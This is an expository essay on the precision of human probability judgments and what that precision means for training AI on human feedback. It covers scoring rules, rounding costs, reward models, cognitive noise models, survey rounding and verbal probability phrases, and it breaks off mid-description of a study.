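# How finely people can judge probabilities, and what that means for training AI on human feedback

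## The basics of scoring probability judgments and training on feedback

People who train and check AI systems often have to judge probabilities, such as how likely a claim is to be true, how sure they are of a verdict, or how much better one answer is than another. For example, an AI system might give a 62% chance that a government will fall before the end of the year, while the overseer (a person whose judgments are used to train, grade or check an AI system) can say only that this is a bit more likely than not. That phrase fits 55% or 65% about as well as 62%. Whether the missing precision matters depends on how developers use the judgment and on which of several meanings of "precision" is intended.

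The fineness of probability judgments can mean their granularity, the number of distinct values that a scale offers or that a person uses. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers entered percentages. Of these forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five, so about a quarter used finer values. But a forecaster who types 62% instead of 60% may not be able to tell the two apart, so counting the values people use does not measure their resolution, the smallest difference in probability that they can reliably distinguish.

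Neither granularity nor resolution shows whether the extra digits make forecasts more accurate. Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis and whom Friedman and colleagues quote, saw little difference between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. That claim is about accuracy, so one can test it only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Granularity and resolution don't always match either, since someone with poor resolution can still use all 101 positions of a percentage slider, and someone with good resolution may have only three words to choose from. Digits that no single judge could defend may even carry information when many judgments are averaged.

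### Scoring a probability

One outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives a 62% chance that a government will fall, neither its fall nor its survival shows whether 62% was right. Over many forecasts, we can measure calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events they put at 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

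Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. Forecaster A says 30% every morning, so A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Forecaster B says 40% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one. B is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and anyone who notices the pattern can read B's 40% as "rain" and B's 10% as "dry". Relabelling can't make A's forecasts discriminate, because they are the same every day.

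The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The 62% forecast scores 0.144 if the government falls and 0.384 if it does not. Forecaster A averages 0.21 and forecaster B 0.115, so B scores better despite the poor calibration. The Brier score is the sum of a loss from miscalibration and a loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently, a finding that the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces to the 1960s. Older papers call the second part "resolution", which here does not mean the smallest difference a judge can detect.

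Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. He wanted a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Scoring forecasters on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 62% likely expects an average gap of 0.47 from reporting 62%, but only 0.38 from reporting 100%. If the gap is squared, forecasters expect the best score only when they report what they really believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

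The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, usually with a minus sign so that lower is better. With natural logarithms, the 62% forecast scores 0.48 if the government falls and 0.97 if it does not. The two scores differ most on confident errors. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong gets a barely worse 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a wrong forecast of 100% scores infinity. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

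Such differences are easier to see in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 62% has 0.49, 1% has −4.6, and 0.1% has −6.9. The last two probabilities are less than one percentage point apart, but they are further apart in log-odds than 50% and 90%.

### What rounding costs

How much accuracy does a coarse answer throw away? For a calibrated forecaster the Brier score gives a clean answer. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is

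p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is there even for a perfect report, because the event is uncertain. Reporting q instead of p therefore adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. If the overseer takes "a bit more likely than not" to mean 55%, and 62% is correct, this adds 0.07², or about 0.005.

Suppose a forecaster divides the probability scale into bins of width w, treats all probabilities in a bin as one value, and reports the bin's midpoint. The error then lies between −w/2 and w/2. If forecasts are spread evenly, every error in that range is equally common, and the average squared error is w²/12. The bins in the table below follow the ways of expressing uncertainty that Friedman and colleagues compared, with ten-point bins added. The last column compares the average squared error with 1/6, the average Brier score of a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities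 are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Bin width | What 62% becomes | Added Brier score | Increase over 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-point bins | 0.10 | 65% | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Seven bins (a standard list of phrases such as "likely") | 0.14 | 64% | 0.0017 | 1% |
| Three bins (low, moderate or high confidence) | 0.33 | 50% | 0.009 | 6% |
| Two bins (verbs such as "we judge") | 0.50 | 75% | 0.021 | 12.5% |

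The penalty from rounding grows with the square of the bin width, so the first few added bins reduce it most. Going from two bins to seven lowers the penalty by about 0.019, while going from ten-point bins to exact percentages lowers it by at most 0.0008. On these assumptions, an overseer who judges probabilities in ten-point steps loses very little accuracy.

The derivation covers only the loss from the scale, and poor resolution adds a separate loss. If a person's numbers scatter at random around the right probability with a standard deviation of ten points, the scatter adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected Brier score. That is twelve times the loss from ten-point bins. A finer scale would not help such a person much, but averaging the judgments of several such people might.

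Rounding can improve a miscalibrated person's score. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 80% of the time incurs a miscalibration penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225, per report. If they can say only "high confidence", and readers interpret that as 83%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, the penalty falls to about 0.001. Friedman and colleagues suggest that vague language might help overconfident analysts for this reason. But when they rounded real forecasts, scores mostly got worse, especially those of the best forecasters.

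Under the Brier score an error of four points costs the same anywhere on the scale. Reporting 5% when the truth is 1% adds 0.0016, and so does reporting 54% when the truth is 50%. Under the log score, the expected cost of reporting q instead of p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For 54% in place of 50% it comes to 0.0032. For 5% in place of 1% it comes to 0.0247, about eight times as much. The direction of the error matters too: saying 1% when the truth is 5% costs 0.041.

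*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between the Brier and log scores through the decisions a forecast might guide. Different people act at different probability thresholds, θ. One might carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%, while another might evacuate a building if the chance of danger is above 1%. Any proper score is a weighted sum of the losses such people suffer from a bad forecast. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score weights each in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 50% and about 34 at 3%.

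So choosing a score means judging which differences between probabilities matter. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found it unacceptable that the log score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He may be right for many everyday questions. But when the event is a disaster, a 1% chance means ten times the expected harm of a 0.1% chance, and a score that hardly separates them seems inadequate.

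If an overseer's scale has no value between 0% and 10%, a judgment of 3% rounds to 0%. When 3% is the right probability, this rounding raises the expected penalty by only 0.0009 under the Brier score but makes it infinite under the log score. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed, and they had to alter those values before they could compute log scores.

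### Training on human feedback

Scoring rules grade a probability once the outcome is known. Much of the human judgment used to train AI is never checked against an outcome in this way, because developers use it directly as a training signal. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Next they collect people's preferences between different answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a numerical score. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started.

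In an early success at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

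Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The difference between the two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers A. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.49 for A means 62%. During training, the reward model's loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which is the log score. The reward model is therefore trained to forecast human choices with good probabilities.

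This has a useful consequence for coarse judgment. If 62 people out of 100 prefer A, the loss on those 100 choices is lowest when the scores differ by 0.49. Nobody had to say "62%", or even to have an opinion finer than "A" or "B". The graded quantity comes from the pattern of disagreement. (Whether that disagreement measures quality is another matter, since people may also differ in taste.)

In practice, developers rarely have 100 opinions on one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought a single label per comparison so they could cover more pairs, which meant their reward model had to combine information from similar cases. The labels were noisy. Two labelers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

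Human comparisons are now only one part of training. Lambert describes 2026 training recipes that also include long training on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and preference data from AI models instead of people. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. Human judgment still has a clear role where no automatic check exists, and people tend to be least sure of themselves in those cases.

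Probability judgments enter the process in several places, most directly when labelers state their confidence. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats as an open question whether giving more weight to confident ratings would improve training.

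Other scales record strength of preference, for example in five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) lists AI projects whose feedback scales have between 3 and 19 points. Strength of preference is different from confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. An overseer can be 95% sure that A is slightly better, or 60% sure that A is far better because the judgment depends on one doubtful fact. Developers have often discarded both strength and confidence before training and kept only which answer was preferred.

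In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, giving a verdict that may be a probability. The worry here is less about average accuracy than about small errors that add up. UK AISI points out that such methods depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not drastically change the outputs. A judge who cannot tell 55% from 62% will constantly introduce small changes.

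The last place is the opening example, where the AI outputs a probability and the overseer has to grade it. Once the year is over, the Brier score or the log score can grade the forecast without any human opinion about 62%. Before then, and for questions that won't resolve for decades, the overseer's own estimate may be the only standard. If the overseer reads "a bit more likely than not" as 55% and grades forecasts by their distance from it, 62% and 48% get the same mark, even though they are on opposite sides of even odds.

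## Noise and steps in people's sense of probability

An overseer who cannot tell 55% from 62% may have a continuous but noisy sense of probability. The same claim might seem 55% likely on one occasion and 69% likely on another, with the impressions averaging 62%. Or the overseer may have only a few distinct levels of probability, so that 55% and 62% fall into the same level and always feel alike. In both cases the overseer would answer "a bit more likely than not". Developers can reduce the noise by averaging more judgments, but an overseer with fixed levels will give the same answer each time.

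### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, and that they sometimes misread a memory. Someone who wonders how often it rains in Ireland recalls a number of days and counts the rainy ones. With a small probability d, the person takes a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If P is the true share of rainy days in memory, the average estimate is

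P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

These random errors pull the average estimate towards 50% instead of cancelling out. If nearly every day in memory is dry, nearly every possible mistake counts a dry day as rainy. With d = 0.25, a share of 0% gives an average estimate of 25%, 62% gives 56%, and 90% gives 70%. Psychologists call this avoidance of the extremes "conservatism".

The formula also accounts for why people's estimates for the separate parts of an event usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. For n mutually exclusive parts, the model predicts an excess of (n − 1)d. But when two mutually exclusive events cover every possibility, the estimates add up to 100% on average, because noise raises one as much as it lowers the other. Random scatter can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "cold and windy" as more likely than "cold". If the two probabilities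 are close, chance will often put the estimates in the wrong order.

Costello and Watts looked for a prediction that rival theories would struggle to match. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. In their model, each of the four estimates contains the same extra d, which is added twice and subtracted twice. The d terms cancel, so people's answers should combine to zero on average even though each answer is biased. They tested this on 83 people who had judged 12 pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100. The combination averaged 0.66 points, although the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. In a second experiment, with 66 people, combinations in which one d should remain averaged 25 points, and those in which two should remain averaged 51. Both figures imply a d of about 0.25.

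The agreement was less exact than the headline result suggests. In the second experiment, the original combination averaged −3.9 points and a similar one averaged +3.8, and pooling them gave −0.01. Each of the two separate averages is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat its 594 values as independent. The model seems to be a good approximation with some remaining bias.

### The Bayesian sampler

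Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain conservatism without misread memories. On their account people draw a small mental sample of remembered or imagined cases, and then allow for its being small. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit. If S of N imagined throws hit, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β),

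where β describes what the person expects of probabilities in general. A β below 1 means expecting most of them to be near 0% or 100%. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 67%.

Averaged over many samples, this again gives (1 − 2d)P + d, with d = β/(N + 2β), so average judgments of simple events cannot distinguish the two models. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, instead uses the variation in a person's repeated answers. Both models imply that this variation is greatest near 50%, but their predictions differ for events the person thinks impossible. Misreading memories raises the average estimate for an event the person thinks impossible and also makes the estimates vary. The Bayesian adjustment raises each estimate for such an event by the same amount, so the variation falls to zero at average estimates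 slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

Sundh and colleagues analysed four experiments, each with 59 to 111 people, mostly students, who answered every question three times. All four experiments showed the pattern that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The pattern was statistically reliable in only 76 of the 323 individuals, which the researchers had expected with so few repetitions. They do not rule out that people also misread memories. The fitted sample size was only 2.7 to 6.7 cases per judgment. The fitted d was between 0.04 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in the earlier weather study.

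How finely an overseer can judge probabilities depends more on the sample size than on which model is right. The fitted curves imply that when a person's answers to a question average 50%, their standard deviation is 17 to 26 percentage points. The probabilities of two claims would have to differ by roughly 17 to 25 points for such a person to rank them correctly three times out of four. That is a lot of noise, though these were quick judgments about weather and news events, and an overseer who takes time over one claim may do better.

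The Bayesian sampler also blurs the line between noise and steps. A sample of five cases can contain only zero to five hits, so with β = 0.3 the possible estimates are 5%, 23%, 41%, 59%, 77% and 95%. Each judgment is coarse, but chance decides which value comes up, and the average over many samples can be anything in between. (Real people do give answers between these values, so the model needs some further noise in how they respond.)

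### The distortion of small and large probabilities

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. A graph of judged against true probability has the shape of an inverted S. According to Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, this happens when people estimate frequencies, rate their confidence and choose between gambles. A straight line in log-odds describes it well:

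log-odds(judged p) = γ × log-odds(p) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀).

Here p₀ is the probability that people judge correctly, and γ is the slope. A slope of 1 means no distortion, and a slope below 1 gives the inverted S. If γ = 0.6 and p₀ = 50%, people judge 62% as 57%, 1% as 6% and 0.1% as 1.6%. The tenfold difference between the last two shrinks to less than fourfold, which is a serious problem if the event is a disaster.

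Zhang, Ren and Maloney proposed in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (2020) that people represent probabilities on an internal log-odds scale of limited length. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2020), Maloney compared the brain to a microscope with variable magnification, because the brain can cover a wide range of probabilities coarsely or a narrow range finely. The probabilities of different causes of death, for instance, are all tiny, so a narrow range is enough. If this is right, how finely a person can judge probabilities depends on the range they are considering, and an overseer who sees only rare risks might learn to tell 0.1% from 1%.

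Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, derive the distortion from noise. Suppose the brain stores a probability as log-odds plus random noise with standard deviation σ, then makes the best guess it can from the noisy signal. In percentage terms the noise is about σp(1 − p). With σ = 0.4 that is 10 points at 50%, but only 0.4 points at 1%. Because the noise is larger towards the middle, a signal that reads 10% is more likely to have come from a somewhat higher probability than from a lower one, and the best guess moves up. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the noise is small, the average shift is

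2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which turns a true 10% into an average of about 12.3%. Above 50% the shift is downwards.

Tong and colleagues compared several such models on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots on a screen were black or white. Models with equal precision across the scale could not reproduce the inverted S, and the bounded log-odds model could not reproduce the scatter of the answers. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, attribute the distortion to the ends of the scale instead. When they added an artificial boundary at 50%, a second curve appeared, which a fixed log-odds transformation would not produce. The cause is still disputed, but in all these accounts random noise in a person's mind leads to a systematic error in their answers.

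### A small number of levels

The case that people's sense of probability comes in steps goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can sort stimuli into only about seven categories, plus or minus two, when they judge them one at a time. The figure was 9 or 10 for the position of a pointer on a line. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2004) extended the idea to probability in *Probabilistic Judgment by a Coarser Scale*. They suggest that people first place an event in one of a few internal categories, separated by whatever anchors come to mind, and produce a number only when someone asks for one. People can still make finer distinctions by comparing two events, because each event then serves as an anchor for the other.

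Sun and colleagues used this to defend the physicians in a well-known study. Of 100 physicians, 95 put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the correct answer was about 8%. Perhaps they only meant "likely" and picked a number to match. That defense seems generous, since even someone who could only tell likely from unlikely should have called an 8% chance unlikely.

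Their own experiment used poker hands with winning chances from 5% to 90%. Six graduate students saw two cards, estimated the chance of winning, and then said whether their estimate was above or below a number on the screen. In the coarse condition the number was 30 or 60, and the students were right 76.4% of the time. In the fine condition it was always five points above or below the true chance, and they were right 56.0% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

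The study was very small. It shows that the students' resolution was poor, but not that they used discrete levels, because noise explains the result just as well. In the fine condition the number was always close to the truth, while in the coarse condition it was often 20 or more points away. If the students had continuous estimates with normally distributed noise, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 33 points for them to be right 56% of the time at a distance of five points. With the same noise, they would be right about 78% of the time in the coarse condition, which is very near the actual figure.

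Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, tested for levels more directly. They had 87 people choose between gambles on roulette wheels that were partly gold. One option was a single wheel that paid if it stopped on gold, and the other was a pair of wheels (three in the last experiment) that paid only if all of them did. A computer adjusted the share of gold on the single wheel until the person chose each option equally often. If the paired wheels are 58% and 47% gold, someone who multiplies correctly should be indifferent when the single wheel is 27% gold. Each person made between 600 and 1,000 choices, covering 12 to 20 combinations of wheels.

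Tee and Taylor then fitted each person's choices with a smooth distortion curve and with versions of the curve cut into 2, 4, 8, 16 or more equal steps. They left out people who repeatedly rated a combination as likelier than one of its parts. Of the remaining 76, they classed 59 as having 16 levels, each 6.25 percentage points wide. To check the method, they simulated a person with practically continuous probabilities 100 times, and none of the simulations was classed as having 16 levels. The method could not determine the number of levels beyond 32.

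This is the best evidence for steps among these studies, but it is weaker than the count of 59 out of 76 suggests. The final analysis favored models with exactly 16 levels because they had fewer adjustable parts, and kept them unless a more flexible model fitted significantly better. So for many of the 59, the data may only have failed to rule out 16 levels. The simulated person also followed the same family of smooth curves that Tee and Taylor fitted, so a real person whose curve has some other smooth shape might look stepped, especially with so few combinations to fit. Judging how much of a wheel is gold also depends partly on eyesight, which an overseer does not use to decide whether a claim is true.

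### Jumps in a running estimate

A different kind of step appears when people track a changing probability. In the ring-box task, a computer draws one ring at a time from a box of red and blue rings and puts it back. After each draw, the participant can move a slider to estimate the percentage of blue rings. In several studies, people left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it in a jump. The researchers took this as a sign that people switch between distinct hypotheses about the box instead of adjusting their estimate after every ring.

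Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, challenged this reading. In three of the earlier studies, the true percentage itself changed in jumps. In a fourth, it followed a smooth wave, but only four people were in that condition. Forsgren and colleagues repeated it with 30 people, who made 2,000 estimates each. Errors were much larger, and some people's estimates did not move in clear steps.

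They then noticed that participants in the earlier studies had known the contents of the box could change, and that moving the slider took more effort than repeating the last answer. In a second experiment, again with 2,000 draws per person, they varied both factors among 60 people. In the low-effort version, the slider followed the mouse, so giving a new answer took little more effort than repeating the old one.

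| Told that the box could change | Effort to change the answer | Average error | Average draws between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 28 points | 7.9 |
| Yes | Low | 26 points | 5.0 |
| No | High | 31 points | 39.6 |
| Yes | High | 16 points | 10.1 |

Only the setup in the last row, which copied the earlier design, reproduced its result of long pauses with fairly accurate estimates. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that people may update an inner estimate continuously and move the slider only when the change seems worth the effort. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019) found that a gradual running average, biased towards equal odds, described people's behaviour in a related task slightly better than the alternatives tested.

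Even in the original studies, jumps over time would not have shown that people distinguish only a few levels of probability. Someone who moves from 43% to 51% after a dozen draws is giving precise estimates but rarely changing them. For anyone collecting judgments from overseers, it matters more that people may repeat an answer because changing it takes effort.

### How noise lets averaging undo rounding

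Suppose an overseer's belief in a claim is 63% and the overseer reports it to the nearest ten. Without noise, every report is 60%, and so is the average of a thousand reports. Now suppose the belief varies between reports, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of ten points. About 37% of the reports will be 60%, 31% will be 70%, 18% will be 50% and 10% will be 80%, with a few further out. Each report is still a multiple of ten, but the average of many reports approaches 63% because reports above 60% are more common than reports below it. Engineers add noise for this purpose and call it dither.

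The number of reports needed follows from their variance. The noise contributes 0.1², and rounding to tenths contributes 0.1²/12, the average squared rounding error from the previous section, for a total of 0.0108. The standard error of an average of n reports is √(0.0108/n), which falls to one percentage point at about 108 reports. Without rounding it would take 100, so with this much noise, rounding adds only about eight reports. If the noise has a standard deviation of 18 points, as in some of the experiments by Sundh and colleagues, it takes about 330 reports.

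Too little noise leaves some rounding error in the average. With a standard deviation of two points, the belief of 63% rarely crosses the boundary at 65%, and the average is 61.6%. A standard deviation of five points is enough to bring the average within a tenth of a point of 63%. Differences between people can also remove rounding error. Tee and Taylor found that the same number of levels fitted most people, but that the boundaries fell in different places. If boundaries are spread evenly across a group and each person reports the middle of a level, the group's average is right even though no individual's answers vary.

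The average of two answers in multiples of ten is a multiple of five, and averaging three answers gives even finer steps. In Costello and Watts's simulation of an earlier experiment, averaging two rounded answers raised the rate of conjunction fallacies from 16% to 19%. Rounding had hidden some of the errors by making the two probabilities look equal, and averaging separated some of them again. The finer values contained real information about the simulated judgments, including their mistakes.

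All this requires the noise to be unbiased. In the probability theory plus noise model with d = 0.25, reports of a 63% belief average 56.5%, however many there are. Anyone who knows d can reverse the formula and recover 63%, but this doubles the standard error, so a precision of one point takes about 430 reports instead of 108. The log-odds distortion needs a similar correction, and estimating the distortion takes questions with known answers.

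The noise must also be independent from one report to the next. One person who answers the same question 108 times will remember earlier answers, and even fresh mental samples may resemble each other, as Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*. Different people share sources and habits of thought. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

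0.0108 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.1, the standard error never falls below 3.3 points, even with a million reports. An error that everyone shares does not shrink at all as reports are added. If a convincing but false citation raises every overseer's belief from 63% to 73%, more reports will only give a more precise estimate of 73%.

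## How the answer format changes the probability people give

An overseer who is about 63% sure of a claim may answer "60%" on a form that asks for a percentage, "likely" on one that offers phrases, and "2 in 3" on one that asks for odds. Some of the coarseness of human judgments therefore comes from how people report their beliefs, and some from the beliefs themselves. The difference matters to developers because they can redesign a form more easily than they can change how finely people think.

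### Heaping on round numbers

The Health and Retirement Study is a large survey of Americans aged 50 and over. Every two years, interviewers ask respondents for the percent chance of a few dozen future events. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analyses the answers from 2002 to 2014, an average of 107 per person. The answers pile up on round numbers, which survey researchers call heaping, and the form of the heaping depends on the question.

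| Event | 50% | 0% or 100% | Other multiples of ten | Other multiples of five | All other numbers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 or beyond | 21.9% | 20.4% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Stock market higher in a year | 33.5% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Leaving any inheritance | 5.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Medical costs above $8,000 next year | 7.9% | 26.0% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

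On most questions, fewer than 3% of answers were more precise than a multiple of five, compared with about a quarter of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. But a round answer can also be a person's actual estimate. For example, people who own a house and have children may be practically certain that they will leave an inheritance, and so answer 100%.

About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. This fits the idea that the noise in people's probability judgments, measured in log-odds, is roughly constant across the scale. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests tended to round less.

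An answer of 50% might mean exactly 50% or anything from 25% to 75%. Manski and Molinari proposed in 2010 that researchers could find out which by looking at the person's other answers. The 2018 version of their method has two stages.

In the first stage, researchers infer how coarsely each person rounds, separately for questions about health, personal finances and the economy, and separately for the middle of the scale (25% to 75%) and its two ends. They classify a person as rounding to the nearest five, say, only if at least two answers are that fine, one of which may come from a different group of questions. Someone whose answers about personal finances are 5%, 85%, 30% and 60% counts as rounding to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle.

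The second stage replaces each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it. For this person, 85% becomes 82.5% to 87.5%, and 60% becomes 55% to 65%. If someone only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% becomes 25% to 75%.

The rule requires two fine answers because making the range too narrow is worse than making it too wide. A range that is too narrow may exclude the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it and only makes the analysis less precise.

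The method works only if people have stable rounding habits. To check this, Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories by the finest answer they gave in each wave of the survey. Between one wave and the next, about 42% stayed in the same category and about 80% stayed in the same or a neighbouring one, which they call remarkable. But two of the categories contain about three quarters of the respondents. If people's categories in 2008 and 2010 had been unrelated, about 31% would have matched anyway, and about 72% would have been the same or neighbouring. So rounding habits do persist, but much less strongly than the 80% suggests. (The test is also a harsh one, since a single unusually fine answer moves a person to another category.)

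We can't tell, even from a correct range, whether the person had a more precise belief. Someone who always answers in tens may think 63% and say 60% to keep things simple, or may have nothing more exact in mind.

### Asking people whether they rounded

The same economists tried to separate these cases in 2016 by adding follow-up questions to the Health and Retirement Study. Interviewers asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it, then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. People who said they had rounded were asked to answer again without rounding, and could give a range if they were uncertain.

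Of the 1,255 people in the analysis, 35% said their first answer was exact. Another 14% had rounded their first answer and then gave a single number. The largest group, 47%, had an imprecise probability, and nearly all of them gave a range. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth were at least 80 points wide.

When an interviewer asked the 14% not to round, nearly all of them still answered in multiples of ten, which suggests that rounding was not mostly hiding sharper beliefs. Of these 180 people, about 36% gave a finer answer the second time, 52% stayed at the same fineness, and 12% gave a coarser one. Of the 65 finer answers, 49 moved from 0%, 50% or 100% to another multiple of ten. The number of people whose answer was not a multiple of ten fell from 26 to 19.

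So rounding when people report their answers explains only part of the coarseness, at least for this question. About one person in seven had a single number in mind and rounded it, and that number was rarely finer than a multiple of ten. Nearly half had no single number in mind.

Missing information explains some of that imprecision. Interviewers also asked 578 of the respondents how likely they were to buy insurance for long-term care, and 42% had an imprecise probability. The share fell to 25% when respondents were told to assume that they would not develop dementia, and to 17% when they were told to assume that they would. The format was the same each time, so the change must have come from what people were assuming.

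The researchers treated the second answer as the person's true belief, but acknowledged that the follow-up questions might make people change their minds. This seems to have happened fairly often. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their first number, usually by more than five points. Of the 78 who volunteered a range first and then had to choose a number, over 90% chose one inside the range. Many first answers were probably quick guesses, which can be wrong by more than rounding would explain.

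An answer that people call exact can also be far from accurate. Among those who said their first answer was exact, 35% had put their chance of dementia at 0%. Estimates of the lifetime risk for broadly similar people in the long-running American Framingham Heart Study range from 14% to 25%, depending on age and sex. Some other estimates are higher.

The follow-ups also tested the common suspicion that people say 50% to mean they have no idea. Of those who first said 50%, 48% had an imprecise probability, compared with 54% of those who first gave an answer other than 0% or 50%. The median width of the ranges was 20 points in both groups. So 50% was about as meaningful as other answers in this survey.

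### Words and numbers

Many organisations tell their analysts to express probabilities in words, and publish a table that gives each phrase a numerical range. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in the US intelligence standard and 60% to 90% in NATO's. If readers understood the phrases to mean exactly these ranges, forecasts would lose little accuracy, since rounding probabilities to seven bins adds only about 0.0017 to the expected Brier score. Two large experiments tested whether readers understand the phrases this way.

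In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the report's authors had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four formats: the phrase alone, a link to the table of official ranges, a pop-up with the official range, or the range in brackets after the phrase.

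The main measure of agreement was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span the two ranges cover. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If a participant says 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
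|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them at all. Those who opened the table did so for only two of the eight statements on average. But even among people who used the pop-up at least once, the overlap was only 49%.

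*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added a numbers-only format. Its 1,202 participants each read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. The forecast gave the probability as a phrase ("likely" or "unlikely"), as NATO's numerical range for that phrase, or as both. The study randomly assigned participants to one of these formats, to a high or low probability, and to a forecast that half the civilians would survive or that half would die. Everyone saw NATO's table first, but half of the words-only group saw a version without the numbers.

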